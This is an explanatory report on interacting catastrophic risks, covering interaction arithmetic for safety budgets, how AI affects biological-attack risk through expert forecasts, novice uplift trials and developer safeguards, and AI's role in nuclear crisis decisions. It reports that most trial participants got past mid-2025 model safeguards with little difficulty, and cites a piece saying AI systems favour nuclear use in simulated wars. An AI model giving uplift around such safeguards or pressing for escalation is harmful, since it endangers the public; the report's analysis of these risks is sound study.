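# Allocating safety effort when catastrophic risks interact

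## What does it mean for catastrophic risks to interact?

A global catastrophe is an event, such as a large nuclear war or a severe pandemic, that kills or seriously harms people across the world. Governments and charitable funders usually divide the work of preventing such events by cause, with some staff working on disease, some on nuclear weapons, and some on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). But these dangers affect one another. An AI system might help someone start an epidemic or help a laboratory stop one, and a war might destroy the institutions that would have kept a powerful AI system in check. A funder who assesses each danger separately and funds work on the worst one can therefore misjudge what the money achieves.

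*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, has a chapter each on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It lists interactions among these hazards as one of four factors that govern how the risks change. Willis and colleagues argue that a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation could raise the risk of war, and that a society weakened by either would be less able to deflect an approaching asteroid. They also argue that AI can multiply other risks but can supply vaccines, monitoring and other protection too. They describe these interactions as scenarios and do not assign probabilities to them.

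### Global catastrophic and existential risk

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms people on a worldwide scale. There is no agreed threshold for how large the event must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of the scale. Some other researchers use the death of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title gives no number and refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

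Existential risk is a narrower category, covering the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definitions vary here too, and the differences matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) shaped much of the field's vocabulary, defines it as a risk to humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security* explains that this covers extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. The U.S. Code counts only extinction, so a world in which everyone lived comfortably but had irrevocably lost control to AI systems would not be an existential catastrophe under the statute.

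Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat that last case, permanent disempowerment, as an existential outcome in its own right, and note that it could arrive gradually without any disaster. They also insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention fails, why no group of survivors adapts, and why recovery never comes. A different catastrophe could affect any of these steps. For example, humanity might recover from a nuclear war if medicine and trade still worked, but fail to recover if a pandemic struck during the rebuilding.

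### Why the probabilities do not add

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a war between great powers this century and a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic, and that neither affects the other. The two figures sum to 13%, but the chance that at least one of the events occurs is 12.7%. To see why, picture 1,000 equally likely futures. War happens in 100 of them and the pandemic in 30. Since the events are independent, a tenth of the 30 pandemic futures also contain a war, and adding 100 to 30 counts those three futures twice. In symbols:

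P(war or pandemic) = P(war) + P(pandemic) − P(both) = 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.003 = 0.127

The correction is 0.3 percentage points. Estimates of catastrophic risk are far less precise than that, so if this were the only problem, a funder could simply add the risks together.

There is a further difficulty, because the calculation assumed independence. In general, the chance of both events is the chance of the war multiplied by the conditional risk of the pandemic, which is the probability of a pandemic given that a war has happened. Conditional risks are common in this field, even when they aren't called that. For example, Ord's 2020 estimate of the existential risk from AI over the following century was 10%. He explained in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that this came from a 50% chance that people would create something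 more intelligent than humanity and a 20% conditional risk that they would lose control of their future if they did.

A conditional risk may be high because the two events share a common cause, even if neither event causes the other. For example, hostility between two great powers could start a war and also push each side to deploy AI systems before testing them properly. If the fighting itself had no effect on the danger from AI, an outbreak of war would still be a sign that this danger was greater, but avoiding the war by luck would not reduce it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a technical version, in which essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure and so may fail together.

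### Three sources of non-additivity

Three different things can stop the effects of safety work from adding up, and arguments about priorities often run them together.

One catastrophe may change the probability or the severity of another: a pandemic that breaks down governments could make nuclear war more likely.

The goal may require surviving every catastrophe. For example, preventing an engineered pandemic preserves little of the future if a nuclear war destroys it a decade later.

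One project may also change what another achieves, even when both address the same risk. For example, detecting an outbreak early makes a vaccine stockpile more useful because doctors can give the doses sooner.

Causal links between catastrophes can be far larger than the double-counting correction. Keep the war at 10% and the pandemic at 3% in a world without war, but suppose that war would raise the chance of the pandemic tenfold, to 30%. The overall chance of a pandemic becomes

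0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 30% = 5.7%

which is nearly twice the original figure. The chance of suffering both disasters rises from 0.3% to 3%. Oddly, the chance of at least one disaster stays at exactly 12.7%, because all the additional pandemics fall in futures that already contained a war. An analyst who tracked only the probability of "some catastrophe" would miss the link entirely. It shows up once the analyst treats the pandemic as the worse of the two, or treats the combination as worse than either.

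Humanity has to survive every catastrophic risk, so the value of reducing one depends on the others. This effect is modest when the risks are small and large when they are big. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of ending humanity's prospects, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one danger raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 points, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%, a gain of another 50. Work on either danger is worth more when the other is under control, which is one reason optimal budgets can differ from a simple ranking.

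### How large can a causal link be?

In the war example, the added pandemic risk of 2.7 percentage points is the product of three quantities: the chance of war (10%), the proportional increase in pandemic risk that war causes (nine, because a tenfold rise adds nine times the original risk), and the pandemic risk without war (3%). If any of the three is tiny, the added risk is tiny too.

Ord used this kind of reasoning against what some people call double catastrophes. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance coincide with a chance of 1 in 10,000, so scenarios that need both tend to add little risk. Correlation can make such scenarios matter, but Ord doubted that it often does. His example was a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that would multiply some other risk by ten. If that other risk is extinction from a natural pandemic, which he put at about 1 in 10,000 per century,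 the added risk is less than 1 in 20,000. He thought it more plausible that moderate warming, by straining governments and international relations, could raise the biggest risks, such as those from AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. With the risk from AI at 10%, that would account for close to one percentage point, about 200 times as much as the extreme climate scenario.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs were what Ord called "very rough kind of guesses", and he invited others to construct scarier cases. He also acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects and the possibility that civilisation collapses. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, suspected that people find chains of disasters persuasive because detail makes a story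 vivid, although every added detail makes it less probable. Ord agreed that this could be right but warned that people can allege bias in almost any argument. The dispute depends on how strongly a damaged society loses its ability to handle other dangers, which a list of separate hazards doesn't show.

### Risk factors

Ord introduced the term "risk factor" to account for these indirect effects. A risk factor raises other catastrophic risks, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. The concept is modeled on public health, where researchers divide illness by disease and also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. To find a factor's contribution to existential risk, researchers can estimate the total risk over the century, then subtract the estimate for a world that is the same except that the factor is gone.

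Great-power war is Ord's main example. He guessed that removing all chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of existential risk over the next century, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Since he put the total risk at 1 in 6, the contribution is about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. Asteroids, a widely recognized existential risk, contribute far less than one point. Because both figures are in percentage points of existential risk, a funder can directly compare a project on US-China relations with one on asteroids.

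The contributions of different factors need not add up to the total risk, because each is estimated with the others in place and factors overlap. For example, preventing great-power war would also remove some of the risk that one might attribute to an AI arms race, so adding the two contributions would count that shared risk twice.

Some catastrophes are also risk factors. *The Precipice* gives nuclear winter and climate change as events that could "leave us more vulnerable to other existential risks". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, reproduces this passage and raises doubts about whether anyone can identify such factors reliably or rank them. Those doubts are fair, because nobody can observe a century without the threat of great-power war, so the figure of a tenth will remain a judgement.

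Ord worried that effort could drift from neglected, specific dangers to popular causes where one more contribution changes little. Education, prosperity and peace probably all lower existential risk (he calls such things security factors), so a person who already wanted to work on one of them can always find an argument that doing so reduces existential risk. A funder who knows that something is a risk factor still needs to know how much a given project would reduce it, and how much that reduction would matter alongside everything else.

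### The interaction term between two projects

Medical statisticians have a measure for that last part. To study two treatments they compare four groups of patients: those who receive neither treatment, those who receive only one or only the other, and those who receive both. The same four cases apply to two safety projects, A and B. Let p₀ be the risk with neither project, p_A and p_B the risk with one of them alone, and p_AB the risk with both. The interaction term is the reduction from doing both, minus the sum of the reductions from doing each alone:

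I = (p₀ − p_AB) − [(p₀ − p_A) + (p₀ − p_B)] = p_A + p_B − p₀ − p_AB

If I is positive, the projects are complements, which means they reduce risk by more together than the sum of their separate reductions. If I is negative, they are substitutes, and a funder who adds up their separate benefits overestimates their combined benefit.

*Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) applied this formula to statins and blood-pressure drugs, using data on 27,020 participants in seven randomised trials. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither drug, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone and 2.7% with both. The drugs reduced the risk by 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points separately and by 1.4 together, so the interaction term is +0.4 points, or four further events prevented per thousand people.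 The confidence interval included zero, however, so these data cannot establish that the drugs are complements. In simulations, 30,000 participants were too few to detect a small interaction reliably. There are no such trials for catastrophes, so claims about how two safety projects combine have to rest on models and on knowledge of how the projects work.

Whether two projects interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, point out that the absence of interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. Suppose a risk is 10%, and each of two projects halves it whether or not the other exists. The projects do not interact on a proportional scale. But either one alone removes 5 percentage points, and together they remove 7.5 rather than 10, so on the additive scale they are substitutes,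 with an interaction term of −2.5. Nova and colleagues consider the additive scale more relevant to allocating treatments, because it measures how many cases are prevented. The same reasoning applies to a safety budget, which is spent to reduce the chance of disaster.

The table sets these cases beside the earlier examples. All figures are percentages, and all but the first row are invented.

| Case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
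|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heart drugs (Nova and colleagues) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Two projects that each halve one 10% risk | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| A removes a 10% risk, B an independent 3% risk; the goal is to avoid both | 12.7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | +0.3 |
| A removes one 50% risk, B another; the goal is to avoid both | 75 | 50 | 50 | 0 | +25 |
| A prevents a war that would raise pandemic risk tenfold, B halves pandemic risk; the goal is to avoid the pandemic | 5.7 | 3 | 2.85 | 1.5 | −1.35 |

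In the last row, the two risks are strongly linked, but the projects are substitutes. Preventing the war also prevents many of the pandemics that project B would otherwise have stopped, so B prevents fewer. A funder therefore can't infer that the two projects reinforce each other just from knowing that war makes pandemics more likely. The link does increase the reduction in pandemic risk from preventing war, from zero to 2.7 points, but this increase is separate from the interaction term.

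## How does AI change the risk of a biological catastrophe?

The war examples used an invented multiplier. Researchers have tried to estimate how much AI actually multiplies the risk of human-caused epidemics by surveying experts and by running trials in which volunteers attempt biological tasks with and without an AI system. Experts surveyed in early 2025 thought one particular advance in AI would make such an epidemic about five times as likely. The trials measured narrower outcomes, and their results range from no detectable benefit to a fourfold gain in accuracy.

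### More attempts or worse outcomes

AI could make a biological catastrophe more likely by giving more people the ability to cause one. It could also help people who already have that ability to produce something more harmful, or less familiar to doctors, than they could have made alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable with more than 50 experts, describes these effects as "lowering barriers and raising the ceiling". Participants linked the lower barriers to general-purpose chatbots and the higher ceiling to specialised software for biological research. Some of them warned against confident claims about either effect, because laboratory work still depends on practical skill and biological experiments give variable results.

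The difference matters to a funder. If AI mostly adds novices who try to spread known diseases, existing vaccines and tests remain useful, and restricting their access to dangerous help removes much of the added risk. Some of those vaccines and tests would not work against unfamiliar diseases. The people behind such diseases would probably be few and skilled, and a chatbot's refusals would hinder them less. Unfamiliar diseases also matter more for existential risk, since extinction would require a far worse event than any epidemic on record.

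Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated both changes for one kind of threat, an epidemic that an individual or a very small group starts on purpose. The model multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with the necessary ability, the share who would try, and the number of deaths if an epidemic took hold. Without AI help, the central estimate is a 0.15% chance per year and 2,000 expected deaths per year. In the main AI scenario, another 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to produce a dangerous virus, and AI systems also help them plan. The chance rises to 1.0% per year and expected deaths rise to 14,000. Righetti kept the deaths per epidemic the same in both cases, so the sevenfold rise in expected deaths comes entirely from the higher probability. If AI also helps people discover unfamiliar viruses, expected deaths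 reach 50,000 per year.

These figures are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the main AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians for the annual chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The model also leaves out state weapons programmes.

### The 2025 forecasts

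The largest survey of expert opinion on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. (Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

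The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year. The institute then described thirteen things that AI systems might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year. Several other capabilities raised the forecast by similar amounts, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. If each annual figure held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% at the higher rate.

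Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level on the test until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had therefore predicted a fivefold increase in risk if AI reached a level that it had already reached, or was about to reach, when they were surveyed.

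The 1.5% estimate could still be wrong. An expert who imagined AI equalling top virologists by early 2026 was imagining general AI progress far faster than expected, which would probably bring other dangerous abilities too. Some of the added 1.2 percentage points may reflect those abilities rather than better troubleshooting advice.

The survey also counts epidemics that are smaller than a global catastrophe as most researchers define one, such as an epidemic that kills 150,000 people. It doesn't show how much of the 1.5% comes from the worst outcomes, so a funder who cares mainly about extinction can't assume that the fivefold multiplier applies to that risk too.

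### Two safeguards and their interaction

The institute also asked about safeguards, using a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce a live virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%. The experts then estimated the risk again with two sets of measures in place. AI developers would keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would stop users from getting round the models' refusals. The law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both sets of measures, the median fell to 0.4%, removing almost nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

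The institute's summary gives only this combined effect. A funder with money for one safeguard would also need the risk with each of them alone. Call these p_A for the AI developers' measures and p_B for DNA screening. In percentage points, the interaction term is

I = p_A + p_B − 1.25 − 0.4 = p_A + p_B − 1.65

The safeguards are complements if the two missing figures, the risks with each safeguard alone, add up to more than 1.65%, and substitutes if they add up to less. Suppose that both safeguards cut the risk by the same proportion, and that neither's effect depends on the other. Either one alone would bring the risk down to about 0.71%, and the interaction term would be −0.24, which makes them substitutes. A funder who paid for only one would get 0.54 of the 0.85 percentage points of risk reduction available from both.

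Suppose instead that most would-be attackers could succeed if either safeguard was missing, so that each alone lowered the risk only to 1.0%. The interaction term would be +0.35, and funding one safeguard would lower the risk by just 0.25 points. Both of these invented cases fit the published result.

The AI developers' measures probably reinforce each other. Preventing people from getting round a closed model's refusals achieves little if they can download an equally capable model that has none. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable favoured layers of defence covering AI models, biological suppliers, detection and emergency response. Extra layers are worth having even when they are substitutes, because any layer may fail.

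### What the trials found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with other tools. The word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. Early evidence was weak, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, describes the studies available then as nascent and often speculative.

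Larger trials have followed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, had experts grade written attack plans that nobody carried out. In each trial, the comparison group had the internet but no AI system.

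| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people with limited training in biology | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |

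The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit research group. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Participants received safety training but were not taught laboratory methods. The AI systems came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges, so the trial tested how much the models could help a novice without those filters.

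Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. The result rules out a very large effect but, with so few successes, not a moderate one. It is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results best fit a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

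Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from AI. Their participants could use several AI systems at once and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The sample was also small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 others did the programming tasks.

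Gupta and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting uplift as material only if AI improved a score by at least a tenth of its scale and the difference was statistically significant. AI also had to help both people who wrote a plan from scratch and people who revised one they had already written. Experts marked the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. No biology score met this standard, although the experts rated the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as equal to an expert's. A finding of "no material uplift" under such a standard does not rule out a smaller effect.

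### Why the results disagree

Computer-based tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong, which people usually acquire through practice. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Yet participants in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI system.

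People may also use AI systems less effectively than they could. In the computer-based study, the AI systems alone often scored higher than novices using them. METR notes that 40% of participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment failed. Novices who had more practice with AI might have done better.

Practical skill accounts for less of the laboratory result than it first seemed. For one of the tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who got the planning stage right. Only 12 of them (about 21%) then succeeded, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for that task and found that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could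 work. The others had flawed plans, often because the AI had given bad advice. Among the 29, the success rate was 41%. This is an upper estimate, since the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work.

They also found that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes and cope better with badly worded requests. The null result therefore describes mid-2025 AI systems and may no longer hold. Trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it ran. METR proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between.

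A larger gap is that these trials tested novices. METR considers studies of expert teams essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. The trials therefore provide some evidence about whether AI makes attempts more likely, but almost none about whether it makes the worst outcomes worse.

### From laboratory skill to epidemic risk

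The risk of an epidemic depends on laboratory skill, how many people want to cause one, whether anyone stops them, and how far the disease spreads. Even a perfect measurement of skill would therefore not give the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to relate skill to epidemic risk. Before the Active Site results were known, they surveyed 30 generalist forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

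The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%. They may have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner because they know the subject well, but a sample of 17 is too small to establish that.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial showed AI raising the success rate from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate was 0.7%, a little more than double the original.

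These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. Forecasters in that survey associated a high score on a written test with a fivefold rise in risk, while these forecasters associated a fivefold rise in actual laboratory success, which is much stronger evidence of danger, with little more than a twofold rise. o3's test result was already public when Parry and colleagues began their survey, so forecasters who agreed with the earlier panel should have put the baseline risk near 1.5%. Parry's forecasters put it at 0.3%, even though their survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, with $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths.

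The two panels may have held different views, and the later panel's answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%. But the contrast suggests that people find it hard to predict how they will react to news about AI. A funder should therefore treat the fivefold figure as a high estimate for what AI systems could do in 2025. Neither the laboratory trial nor the forecasts tied to it give an upper limit for later systems.

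### How AI developers classify and limit the risk

The leading developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Once a model crosses a threshold, such as by giving novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, the developer is supposed to add protections before releasing it. Gupta and colleagues list such frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and note that the frameworks differ substantially in how they define and test the thresholds. The labels that companies give their models under these frameworks are therefore a poor way to compare models from different companies.

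Anthropic put Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, under its stricter AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that this was partly because, in company trials, the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons. They add that earlier trials of this kind had samples of only about eight to ten people. Anthropic says it focuses on biology because a virus can spread far beyond the first target and because advances elsewhere in biotechnology have made some materials easier to obtain.

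In a 2025 statement that Righetti quotes, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for severe harm at $100 billion. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in the main AI scenario at about that much, and concluded that a model with those abilities would meet the threshold.

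Safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that screen for them. Testing can lead developers to improve these safeguards, as it did at Amazon. The Amazon model that Gupta and colleagues studied gave no material uplift in biology but did in the radiological part of the study. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

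It is harder to tell how well safeguards work against determined users. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information from AI systems despite the safeguards in place in mid-2025. They were answering test questions, many of which would look like ordinary science, so the figure doesn't measure how often a system would help with an openly harmful request. It does show the difficulty developers face, because the same knowledge can be used in medicine or to cause harm.

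More recent evidence comes from use outside experiments, and it covers scientists, whom the trials of novices leave out. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research with potentially dangerous applications. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked the activity without being legally required to.

METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because good filters take months to develop and early use reveals where they block legitimate science. The argument is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can still tighten the filters after release.

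### AI in biological defence

AI also helps the people who detect and treat disease. The evidence for this is mostly about speed. *EpidemIQs* (2025) presents a group of AI agents that builds a model of an epidemic, runs simulations and writes up the results in under half an hour, which would take a human expert at least 38.4 hours. That speed could let health officials compare many more responses in the first days of an outbreak. The system is a proof of concept that models how disease spreads through networks of contacts. Its developers have yet to show that it can forecast a live outbreak.

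AI can also speed up laboratory research. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to an automated laboratory, where it designed experiments and used the results to design the next ones. Faster experiments could shorten the search for a vaccine or treatment. People would still have to test the product for safety, manufacture it and distribute it, and those stages may take longer than the research.

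The US Department of Defense has announced a programme to use AI to detect biological threats earlier. BioWatch, an older American system that monitors the air in cities, often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes, and officials came to trust it less, according to the Federation of American Scientists. AI might separate real threats from harmless signals more reliably, but only if its designers have good data on what is normal in each place.

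The surveys' estimates include only part of this benefit. A vaccine that kept a human-caused epidemic below 100,000 deaths would lower the risk that the forecasters were estimating, but lives saved in natural epidemics don't appear in their figures. Suppose, for illustration, that natural epidemics of that size have a 1% chance per year and that AI-assisted detection and treatment cuts this by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points. That would more than offset a 1.4-fold rise in the human-caused risk of 0.3%, which adds 0.12 points, but it would offset only a sixth of a fivefold rise, which adds 1.2 points.

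The balance is less favourable for existential risk. Ord estimates that natural pandemics account for very little of that risk, so better defence against them reduces it only slightly, however many lives it saves. Defences matter here mainly if they also work against diseases nobody has seen before. Faster development of new vaccines could help against such diseases, whereas a larger stockpile of existing vaccines would protect mostly against novices and known diseases, the threats that the trials and surveys have concentrated on.

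## How does AI change the risk of nuclear war?

Forecasts and trials have put numbers on biological risk, but there appears to be nothing comparable for nuclear war. Researchers can't run a trial in which volunteers try to start a war, and governments keep their nuclear procedures and much of their military AI secret. The evidence consists of arguments about how leaders behave in a crisis, some history, and simulations in which language models play the leaders. Most of the arguments concern human decisions. AI could leave leaders less time to decide, mislead them about an attack or a rival's strength, or convince them that waiting would leave them defenceless.

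### Who would decide to launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed, in varying terms, to leaving any decision to use nuclear weapons to people: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). The other two are North Korea and Israel. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites two commitments that are more specific. In late 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

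Wider agreements on military AI are weak. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on its responsible use, but a state that ignores the declaration faces no penalty (Garcia, 2026, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*).

AI Frontiers argues that governments would keep launch decisions in human hands even without such promises. Leaders, especially autocrats, are unlikely to give up their most important decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. There are also technical obstacles: nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and an enemy could feed the system false inputs. Militaries also have little to gain, because they want AI for finding and striking moving targets, but they usually choose nuclear targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals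 from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions, although a secret project would not appear in published requests.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that every nuclear power would hold back from automating launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that expects an attack to kill its leaders has a reason to want retaliation that doesn't depend on them.

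Even when a person decides, AI may shape the information and options that person sees. Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He added that AI systems already advise human strategists and that he expects this to become more common.

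### Less time and more reliance on machines

Nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, cut this to less than ten minutes. These weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI-assisted navigation and control help them manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later and leaders have less time to discard bad ideas. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials considered many of their most dangerous options in the frantic first days and later dropped them.

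AI can also shorten the time leaders have to make decisions, even without new missiles. When one side uses it to process intelligence and coordinate forces faster, the other speeds up to keep pace. Garcia warns that leaders may then feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understand the situation.

A short warning is more dangerous when a country's weapons would not survive an attack. A leader with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, because the submarines could still retaliate afterwards, but a leader whose missiles would not survive has to decide within minutes whether to launch. Shorter warnings and exposed submarines together therefore increase the danger by more than the sum of their separate effects.

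The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's output even when it is wrong, which grows stronger when people are rushed or overloaded. Operators who have seen a system fail may do the reverse and ignore a correct warning. People who rely on AI for years may also lose the skill to do the analysis themselves, and with it the ability to notice mistakes. These problems weaken the safeguard of keeping a human in the loop. An officer who has six minutes and no independent way to check an alarm adds little by approving the system's assessment.

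### Miscalculation about a rival

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this reasoning in a 1995 article that Rendall and colleagues draw on. Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 100 and that each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If both believe the odds are even, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from a war, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. But if each believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war. Matching both expectations would take 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both states.

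AI could produce this kind of mutual overconfidence. Governments can count a rival's missiles and planes, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore reach very different conclusions about the balance of power. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other's hackers had already compromised its systems.

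Governments have made large errors even about weapons they could count. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers, and later more missiles, than the United States. Both beliefs were false, but a commentary in AI Frontiers argues that they contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. It also predicts that opposing military AI systems will first clash in a real conflict, because no state will reveal its abilities in advance.

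False information can also spread during a crisis. AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, and leaders in the United States and Pakistan have reacted to them or promoted them online. Leaders who learn to expect fakes may become harder to fool, but they may also distrust a genuine message that could calm a crisis.

### Crisis simulations with language models

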